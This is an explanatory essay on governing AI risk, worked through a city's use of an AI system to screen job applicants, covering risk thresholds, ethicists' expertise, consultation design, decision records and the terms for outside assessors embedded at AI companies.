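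Ziosi and colleagues report that British nuclear regulation treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as "broadly acceptable". Operators have to reduce risks between these limits to as low as reasonably practicable, a principle known as ALARP. In British law, this means taking every precaution whose cost isn't grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

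Suppose that showing the CV passage beside each statement costs the city €5,000 a year and prevents three of the five wrongful rejections that false summaries cause. The city should do this, since it costs about €1,700 per rejection prevented. A second reader for all 40,000 CVs might cost €400,000 and prevent one more, which the city could reasonably refuse. ALARP is useful because it calls for further reasonable reductions even when a system's risk is already within the limit. Without an upper limit, though, it would permit a terrible risk that was expensive to reduce.

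A limit on the total number of wrongful rejections doesn't control who bears the risk. The city's threshold of 2 a year means an average risk of 1 in 20,000. If both rejections always came from the 200 self-employed applicants, each of them would face a risk of 1 in 100. To address the ethicist's concern about distribution, the city could add a second limit to the register for any single group.

A third approach is to compare a new system with what it replaces. European transport rules require new systems to be at least as safe as existing ones, and many AI companies assess marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline. Ziosi and colleagues warn that the baseline can drift, especially when companies compare their models with competitors' models or their own previous ones. If the city accepted 10% more errors with each yearly update, errors would be 61% higher after five years, even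 if no single increase looked alarming. The city should keep comparing the system's error rate with the recruiters' rate from before it bought the system.

None of these methods shows that a level of risk is morally right. Somebody has to choose the figure, whether one in a billion or two a year, and philosophers haven't found a formula for choosing it.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

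Developers of the most advanced AI models mostly use a different kind of limit. A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers safeguards once a model reaches it. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. These invented examples show the difference for cyberattacks:

| | Capability threshold | Risk threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Example | The model can break into a well-defended network unaided | A 1% chance per year of an attack that causes over $1 billion in damage |
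| Evidence needed | Tests of the model | Tests, plus estimates of attackers, defences and safeguards |
| If the number of attackers doubles | Nothing changes | The model may now exceed the limit |
| If safeguards improve | Nothing changes | The model may now be within the limit |

Murray and colleagues object that capabilities are only a source of risk, and that two abilities can be harmless separately but dangerous together. Ziosi and colleagues add that safeguards are harder to justify if they aren't tied to a particular way harm could happen. They also think capability thresholds work poorly for risks to fundamental rights, because a model's performance doesn't reveal those risks. For example, the version that shuts out the self-employed could still pass every test of ability.

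Companies can fairly defend thresholds based on abilities, because they can test an ability before release, while estimates of catastrophic risk may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. A company under commercial pressure could also choose assumptions that keep its risk estimate just below the limit. Ability thresholds and risk thresholds work best together. Some of the proposals that Ziosi and colleagues review suggest that a regulator could decide how much risk is acceptable, and developers could use risk models to work out which abilities would raise the risk above that level.

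The companies' frameworks are changing quickly. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after its Astra model came close to the "critical" threshold for cyber capabilities, and that new monitoring was adding about 20% to computing costs. The rewrite may make the rules stricter, but a company that revises its threshold just as a model approaches it is like a city that picks its limit after seeing the estimate.

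Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current version, took effect in July. It is built around recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, with rules for external review. An appendix contains notes on the company's AI Safety Levels, which linked capability thresholds to sets of safeguards in earlier versions. The risk reports could bring the policy closer to assessing risk itself. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the version that introduced this approach, welcomes the added transparency but notes that the reports and roadmap still rely largely on the company's own account. It prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep, but worries that competitors will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The policy is still voluntary, so Anthropic decides how much risk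 to accept on behalf of people who had no say in it.

### Whether ethicists are experts

The city can score its technical experts by comparing their forecasts with what happens, but it has no established answer to check an ethicist's judgment against when the question is whether the excluding version is wrong. Ethicists also disagree about basic principles, and they rarely get the kind of feedback that teaches a doctor or a chess player to judge well.

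The usual defence of ethicists' expertise is an analogy with law or mathematics, where years of training make people better at the problems they train on. Ethicists know the main positions and the standard objections to each, and they practise spotting irrelevant differences between cases. There is some evidence that philosophers reason well. *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) cites studies in which philosophers did better than others on simple maths problems with tempting wrong answers, and philosophy graduate students were substantially better than comparison groups at evaluating arguments.

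Judging a particular case is a different skill. Tobia and colleagues point out that the defence works only if philosophers' intuitions differ from other people's and are less sensitive to irrelevant factors. Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested this with 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

In one scenario, a disease was about to kill 800 people. Some participants could save 200 for certain or take a one in four chance of saving all 800. Others saw the same options described by how many people would die. The researchers also used a similar scenario about a nuclear accident. In another part of the experiment, a runaway boxcar was about to kill five people. Participants rated how bad it was to save the five by switching the boxcar to a track where it would kill one person. Half of them also rated pushing someone in front of the boxcar,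 and the other half rated dropping someone in front of it. The researchers varied whether this case or the switch came first.

| What participants did | Group | First condition | Second condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the gamble ("saved" wording, then "die" wording) | Philosophers | 32% | 79% |
| | Other academics | 43% | 83% |
| Rated both boxcar cases equally bad or good (switch case first, then switch case second) | Ethics specialists | 26% | 56% |
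| | Other philosophers | 42% | 52% |

The wording affected philosophers' judgments about as much as everyone else's. The order of the boxcar cases seemed to affect ethics specialists even more than other philosophers, but that comparison included only 99 specialists and the difference could be due to chance. Philosophers who called themselves experts on these problems did no better. Making a randomly chosen half of the participants wait 15 seconds and asking them to consider other ways of describing the case didn't help either, although they took nearly twice as long to answer.

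Some of this might be reasonable. A reader could take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would make the certain option look better. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this reading, because experts would know the numbers are exact. The evidence about general principles is also weaker than the evidence about cases. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), the order of the cases changed how many philosophers endorsed the principle that killing someone as a means is worse than killing them as a side effect. The 2015 experiment didn't reproduce that effect.

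In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann (2021) tested how five kinds of framing affected moral philosophers and laypeople. Overall, framing affected both groups, and the effect was somewhat smaller for philosophers, but not significantly so. By a strict standard, philosophers were affected only by whether a disease case used the word "saved" or "die". Laypeople were also affected by whether the last line of a case about diverting a shark from five swimmers to a fisherman mentioned saving the five or killing the one. Wiegmann later conceded that the shark result would not survive a correction for testing several effects at once, so the philosophers' advantage is uncertain.

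Framing effects are also among the more reliable findings in this field. Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, contrasts them with studies of subtle cues, many of which other researchers have failed to reproduce. Those failures are a reason to discount an older report that a clean smell changes philosophers' moral judgements, but they are not a reason to discount the results in the table.

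In these experiments, people worked alone on artificial cases and typically answered within two minutes. An ethicist who advises the city has weeks, can read the test results and has to defend a view to people who disagree. These conditions probably improve the ethicist's judgment, though none of the experiments tested that.

The city should therefore give a lot of weight to an ethicist's arguments, but very little to a verdict without them. If the ethicist says that the excluding version disadvantages the self-employed for everyone else's convenience, the head of recruitment can check whether that is true and whether it matters. If the ethicist says only "I find it acceptable", the head of recruitment has nothing to check, and a different wording of the question might have changed the answer. The city can test for that by telling one ethicist that the excluding version leaves 99.5% of applicants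 unaffected, and another that it shuts out 200 people a year. If their verdicts differ, the city should show both ethicists both descriptions and ask for their reasons again.

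## Organising the consultation and recording the decision

An ethicist's argument helps the city only if the person who decides receives it and has to answer it. The city therefore needs to settle what each adviser may do before anyone rates a risk.

### Evidence, advice, veto and decision

Evidence is a statement that others can check, such as how often recruiters open a CV before rejecting an applicant. Advice is a recommended course of action, which the decision-maker can reject. A veto is the power to block a choice but not to make a different one. The decision-maker chooses and is accountable for the result.

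People switch roles without noticing. An engineer who reports 2 errors in 400 summaries is giving evidence, but if they add that the system is "safe enough", they have also decided how much risk job applicants should bear.

| | Evidence | Advice | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Error rates, known faults | Which tests and safeguards to add | Only if the system fails a test agreed beforehand |
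| Subject experts, such as recruiters and equality officers | How people use the system, what a mistake costs an applicant | How to organise the work | No |
| Lawyers | Laws and past rulings | How to change or justify a use | Over uses that the law clearly forbids |
| Ethicists | Who bears the risk and who benefits | Whether that is fair, with reasons | No, but a right to a written reply |
| Affected people | Harms they have experienced | What they would accept, and on what terms | Rarely, but a right to demand a second look |

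Not every reviewer should have a veto, because each one can add to the number of acceptable systems that are wrongly blocked. If five reviewers each wrongly block 10% of acceptable systems, independently of one another, together they block 41%. The lawyer needs a veto because the city has no right to break the law, but that veto should cover only what the law clearly prohibits. A lawyer who could block anything that might lead to a lawsuit would be protecting the city's budget rather than the applicants.

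The people affected by an AI system bear its risks, which is a good reason to give them a veto. However, a dozen applicants can't represent 40,000, and the official who chooses the dozen would also be choosing who holds the veto.

The elected council should set the limit on wrongful rejections, because how many the city will tolerate is a political question. The head of recruitment knows the work and should decide whether the system meets that limit, but shouldn't set it, because he or she benefits from faster hiring.

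### The four responsibilities in the EU code of practice

Someone also has to manage the risk after the decision is made. Measure 8.1 of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) divides this work into four responsibilities for providers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, who can sign the code to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The code doesn't bind the city, but the city can divide the work the same way.

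| Responsibility | Task | At a model provider | In the city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise how the organisation assesses and reduces risk | A committee of the board | The council's audit committee |
| Ownership | Manage the risk and respond to incidents | Executives who run research or products | The head of recruitment |
| Support and monitoring | Help the owners and check their work | An executive who doesn't run research or products, such as a chief risk officer | The city's risk officer |
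| Assurance | Tell the oversight body whether the process is adequate | Internal auditors, and outside ones where appropriate | The city auditor or an outside firm |

Separating ownership from monitoring probably matters most. The city reassesses its system if a quarterly check finds 17 or more false summaries. If the head of recruitment ran the check, they would decide whether a borderline summary counted as the seventeenth and then have to explain the result.

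The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) concentrates on Measure 8.1 as the measure most in need of clarification. It interprets the measure by its wording, context and purpose, notes how the measure reflects good practice in other safety-critical industries, and gives providers a detailed checklist. The code requires providers to write a safety framework, which must describe who holds each responsibility.

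The report also covers two neighbouring measures, without which the four titles would mean little. Under Measure 8.2, the people responsible must get enough staff, money, information and computing power. For example, a city auditor who can't see when the software company changed the model can give little assurance about it. Measure 8.3 requires a healthy risk culture, including protection for whistleblowers, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

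A small town may not have four suitable people. It could let one official own the risk and ask a neighbouring town's auditor to do the checking.

### A consultation from start to finish

Suppose the city has tried the system in one department, which receives 2,000 applications a year, and must now decide whether to extend it to its other departments. An official from the audit office, who gains nothing from either decision, organises the consultation.

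The organiser starts with a two-page description of the system that covers the model version, what recruiters see, what the software can't do, and how recruiters worked before they had it. An engineer from the software company and a recruiter both correct the draft. The recruiter mentions that colleagues sort the applicants by score each morning and read from the top. The engineer didn't know this, and it changes the risk, because on a busy day the applications at the bottom may go unread.

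Six people then rate each risk independently, as in the elicitation protocols described earlier. Good evidence supports keeping these first answers private. In 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues at ETH Zurich reported an experiment in which 144 students answered factual questions over five rounds and some could see the others' answers. Those students gave increasingly similar answers and became more confident, but as a group they did not become more accurate.

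Discussion can still help if people answer privately first. In a 2018 study by Joaquin Navajas and colleagues, an audience of 5,180 people answered general-knowledge questions alone and then discussed some of them in groups of five. The average of four groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of private ones. Private first answers are probably even more important in a city hall, because a boss is in the room, which was not the case in either experiment.

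Groups also tend to discuss what everyone already knows. In 2012, Li Lu and colleagues pooled 65 studies, many of which split the evidence among a group's members. Such groups were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had the full evidence. People in a consultation also hold different pieces of the evidence, as only the recruiter knew about the sorting. The organiser should ask each person what they know that the others probably don't.

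The meeting covers only the largest differences. One is over how often recruiters miss the model's errors. The city can settle this with the test on old CVs described earlier.

The other disagreement, about the chance that the model gives disabled applicants lower scores, remains after the discussion. The engineer, a data analyst and two recruiters put the chance at 5%. They rely on a test of 1,000 pairs of CVs that were identical except for a line mentioning a disability. The scores did not differ. The equality officer and a member of a disability organisation put the chance at 65%. They reply that few applicants mention a disability, and that the model is more likely to react to employment gaps and part-time posts, which the test kept the same.

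The average of the six answers is 25%, which none of the experts believes. If such a bias would deprive disabled applicants of 40 interviews a year, the expected loss is 2 interviews on the majority's estimate, 26 on the minority's and 10 on the average. Entering "10" in the register would suggest a moderate problem that calls for moderate measures. The Australian rule of taking the higher rating is more cautious, but it would also hide the disagreement. The register should give both estimates with their reasons, and state that a test with new pairs of CVs that differ in employment gaps and part-time work could show who is right.

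METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, kept a disagreement visible in this way when it reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic had published in August. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), its staff agreed that catastrophic risks from the models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A joint verdict of "low risk" would have been accurate but left out the concern about the threshold.

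Public summaries can also omit the assessors' uncertainty. Anthropic stated in its public report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic added in the private version that it seemed plausible the company did exceed that factor, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. The city's organiser should check any summary for the council against the original ratings.

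The legal and ethical findings come next, on separate pages. Mantelero notes that the EU's traditional ethics review does not specifically focus on fundamental rights, so a favourable ethics opinion doesn't show that a use is lawful. Nor does a finding that a use is lawful show that it is ethical. The city's lawyer finds that the summaries are lawful if applicants know about them, but that the scores may count as automated decisions if recruiters only read from the top of the list. The ethicist objects that the sorted list leaves applications from the same kinds of people unread every day, and recommends a random reading order whatever the law requires. The lawyer's view of who might sue goes in a confidential memo, for the reasons given in the discussion of privilege.

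The head of recruitment then decides and signs the record:

| Entry | The city's record |
|---|---|
| Question | Should the city extend the system beyond the first department? |
| Decision | Summaries, with the CV passage beside each statement, in three departments (6,000 applications a year). No scores anywhere |
| Decided by | Head of recruitment, 1 March 2027 |
| Options rejected | Extending the whole system to all departments; dropping it |
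| Reasons | Even the high estimate is about 1 wrongful rejection a year, and the council's threshold is 2. The test for bias in the scores is not finished |
| Unresolved | Chance that the scores are biased: 5% (four people) or 65% (two people) |
| Dissent | Engineer: "We are giving up a useful feature over a fault that no test has found" |
| Reasons to reopen | The result of the new test, any invented criminal record, a new model version |
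| Dates | Review on 1 June 2027. Permission ends on 1 March 2028 unless the city renews it |

The high estimate comes from the earlier figure of 18 wrongful rejections a year across the city. If the passages prevent three in five, about 7 remain, of which about 1 would be in the three departments. Leaving the scores off lets the city wait for the evidence before acting on either estimate of bias.

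The dissenter should write the dissent, because a chair who summarises it will usually soften it. The dissent is more useful if it includes a prediction. If the engineer predicts that the new test will also find no difference, the city can check in a few months. The end date matters because, without one, the system continues unless somebody acts to stop it.

### Replacing opinions with things people can observe

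Some disagreements arise only because people have to enter an opinion on a form. In *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, a paper for the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), Murphy and Matthews (2026) argue that companies rely heavily on subjective scores for likelihood and impact. Technical teams add more subjectivity when they translate the results for executives, and organisations tend to underestimate their risks. Murphy and Matthews propose breaking both scores down into specific, observable criteria.

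For the city, this could mean replacing "likelihood that recruiters miss an error: medium" with facts from its records:

- the share of rejections in which the recruiter opened the CV for at least 30 seconds;
- the number of rejections each recruiter handles per day;
- the number of days between the last model update and the last accuracy check;
- whether anyone outside the recruitment office can suspend the system.

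Two assessors would probably agree on all four, and a manager who wanted a low rating would have to change the work, not just the wording.

Using criteria still requires judgement, because someone has to choose them and decide how much each counts. A fact that is easy to observe may also be a poor indicator of risk. Criteria lose value once people know about them, since a recruiter, for example, can leave a CV open for 30 seconds without reading it. A fair trial would have two teams rate the same 20 systems separately, then check whether the systems with worse ratings went on to cause more harm. Until someone runs such a trial, the criteria are best used as evidence that raters see before they give their estimates.

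### What ethics reviews and boards have achieved

At Stanford University, researchers who apply to a major AI grant programme must complete an ethical review before they receive any money. They describe the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them, and a panel from several disciplines comments and can ask for more work. Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who designed this Ethics and Society Review, reported in 2021 on its first 41 proposals. The panel most often raised concerns about harm to minority groups, the inclusion of diverse stakeholders, misuse of the research and unrepresentative data. Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58% felt that the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again.

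These are self-reports from people who depend on the funder, there was no comparison group, and a changed design isn't necessarily less harmful. Still, 58% is a lot for a process that many researchers could have treated as paperwork. The timing probably helps, because researchers can change a plan more easily than a finished system. The city could copy this timing by not signing the software contract until it has answered the reviewers' comments.

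Ethics staff inside companies rarely have that kind of leverage. In a 2021 study, Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners in 19 organisations and found that the work often depended on individual initiative while the organisation rewarded other things. Sanna Ali and colleagues reported similar problems in 2023 after interviewing AI ethics workers at technology companies. Product launches took priority, ethical concerns didn't fit the companies' metrics, and frequent reorganisations broke up working relationships. People who objected took a personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised groups. Interviews can't establish how common these problems are, but they suggest that appointing an ethicist achieves little unless a launch has to wait for the ethicist's comments.

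Outside boards have failed more publicly. On 26 March 2019, Google announced an eight-member advisory council on AI. One member soon withdrew, and more than 2,000 employees signed a petition against another, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her positions on transgender people and immigrants. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met. Google had chosen the members and given them no power over its products, so critics could easily see the council as public relations.

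In 2022 the advisory board of Axon, the US company that makes Taser stun guns, voted 8 to 4 against a limited trial of drones armed with Tasers. Weeks later, after a school shooting in Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones for schools. Nine board members resigned, and the company paused the project. Advisers without a veto can therefore have some power if they can resign publicly, but they can use it only once.

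Boards that quietly improve products don't make the news, so these two cases say little about how often boards fail.

### Consulting the people affected

EU law requires only limited consultation. Article 35(9) of the GDPR requires an organisation to seek the views of the people whose data it processes, or their representatives, but only "where appropriate". Article 27 of the AI Act, on fundamental rights impact assessments, contains no duty to consult. A recital, which explains the Act but isn't binding, suggests involving representatives of affected groups. Employers must inform staff and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them, and the city must tell applicants that it uses such a system to help make decisions about them. The UN disability convention goes further by obliging governments to consult disabled people closely, through their organisations, on decisions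 that concern them.

Official guidance can be vague about whether consultation is required. The Australian Government's *Inherent risk assessment* tells officials to consider the perspectives of marginalised groups, because they may not have "the background or life experience" to appreciate the risks. That is a good reason to talk to members of those groups, but an official could follow the instruction by imagining what they would say.

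A random sample won't be enough for the city. Disabled people send 5% of its applications, so if each comes from a different person, a random group of 40 applicants has a 13% chance of including no disabled people. The chance of including none of the 200 self-employed applicants is 82%. The city should reserve places for the groups most at risk, include people it rejected, and pay everyone for their time. It will also learn more from a concrete task than from a general discussion of AI. For example, it could show 40 people the summaries of their own CVs and ask them to mark mistakes, which would provide evidence that engineers can't supply.

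Critics argue that consultation often changes nothing. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on US urban programmes, ranked participation on an eight-rung ladder and classed consultation as tokenism, because officials can listen and then do what they had planned. In 2023 Fernando Delgado and colleagues examined participation in AI projects, partly by interviewing 12 researchers and practitioners. They found that projects mostly collected people's preferences and seldom let them decide what to build, or whether to build it. Mona Sloane and colleagues have warned of "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses people's unpaid input to make its plans look legitimate.

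Participants can also help shape the rule a system follows. For a food charity in Pittsburgh, Min Kyung Lee and colleagues let donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each build a model of how they would distribute donations, and designed an algorithm that combined the models' votes. This took several sessions per person, which is realistic for a charity's main algorithm but probably not for every purchase a city makes.

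The critics are right about consultations that begin after the contract is signed. The city can avoid this problem by publishing a list of what is still undecided before the first meeting, such as whether to show scores or whether applicants can choose a human reader. Afterwards it should publish each request with its answer and reasons, so that residents can see if several consultations in a row have changed nothing. Even a good consultation doesn't amount to consent, because 40 people can't accept a risk on behalf of everyone else.

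### Who pays outside assessors, and what they may publish

Most people in the consultation depend on the city or the software company for their income. Outside assessors can be more independent, depending on who pays them, what they may publish and whether they can stop anything. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both announced that they would let outside assessors work inside their companies.

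Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR would get "employee-like access". A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Apollo Research has described its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce has described its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

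| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk team | Limited to agreed parts of training, testing and internal use | A handful of models, selected tests and records |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them within agreed categories, and decides what falls within them | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request them for non-public information |
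| Other limits on publishing | Anthropic has no veto | Nothing learned from staff, unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |

Of Anthropic's three assessors, METR has the best terms. It lacks access to only a few categories of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and the models' architecture, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. The other two are at earlier stages, with less access and weaker rights to publish.

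OpenAI's terms drew more criticism because its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce says its own access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo must also involve OpenAI before having any substantive talk with employees the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge, and both reactions seem fair.

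All three assessors can disclose how the restrictions affected their work. Transluce will also publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the value and limits of such disclosure. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers are much better off knowing that this evidence is missing, but they still can't check the conclusion.

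Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the evidence itself should be public, because there are no settled methods for auditing claims about loss of control over AI. Anthropic answers that some of the information could help malicious actors or competitors. That justifies some redactions, but Cotra's point is hard to dismiss here. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have interpreted it differently.

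Companies don't always use a contractual right to censor a review. METR published another review in October, under older terms that let Anthropic block the whole text. Anthropic removed nothing, although METR had concluded that risk from misaligned models was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and not because of the company's safeguards. The right to publish matters most when a company wants to block a report.

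Anthropic's standard is that assessors should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for its eleven weeks of work, only free use of Anthropic's models. Transluce isn't accepting payment either, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and equipment. Anthropic does pay the consultancy Accenture directly, but says that a pooled fund or government money would be better and that neither exists yet. It set itself a target of 15 December 2026 for proposing how governments could support such assessors.

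An evaluator that refuses payment can still have other ties to AI companies. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. The essay appeared a month before the October terms, which improved METR's right to publish but not its authority.

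The announced terms give none of these assessors the power to stop a release. Anthropic compares its arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but those examiners have legal authority. At OpenAI, Transluce could prompt a stop indirectly by taking complaints to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings. That committee can halt a release under commitments OpenAI made to Delaware's attorney general in 2025, but it would have to agree with Transluce's warning.

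The city can get better terms because it is the customer. The council, not the recruitment office or the software company, should hire and pay the auditor, and the fee shouldn't depend on the result. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants assessors to allow time for fixing problems before they publish. This makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could use, but more applicants lose interviews while a biased score stays secret. The contract could allow 30 days before publication, with no extensions, limit redactions to personal data and security flaws, and require the auditor to list each redaction.

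It could also let the auditor suspend the system for 14 days, after which the council's audit committee would have to decide whether to continue. If the system saves recruiters a minute per application, a false alarm would add about 4 hours to their work in the three departments, or 26 hours if the whole city used it.
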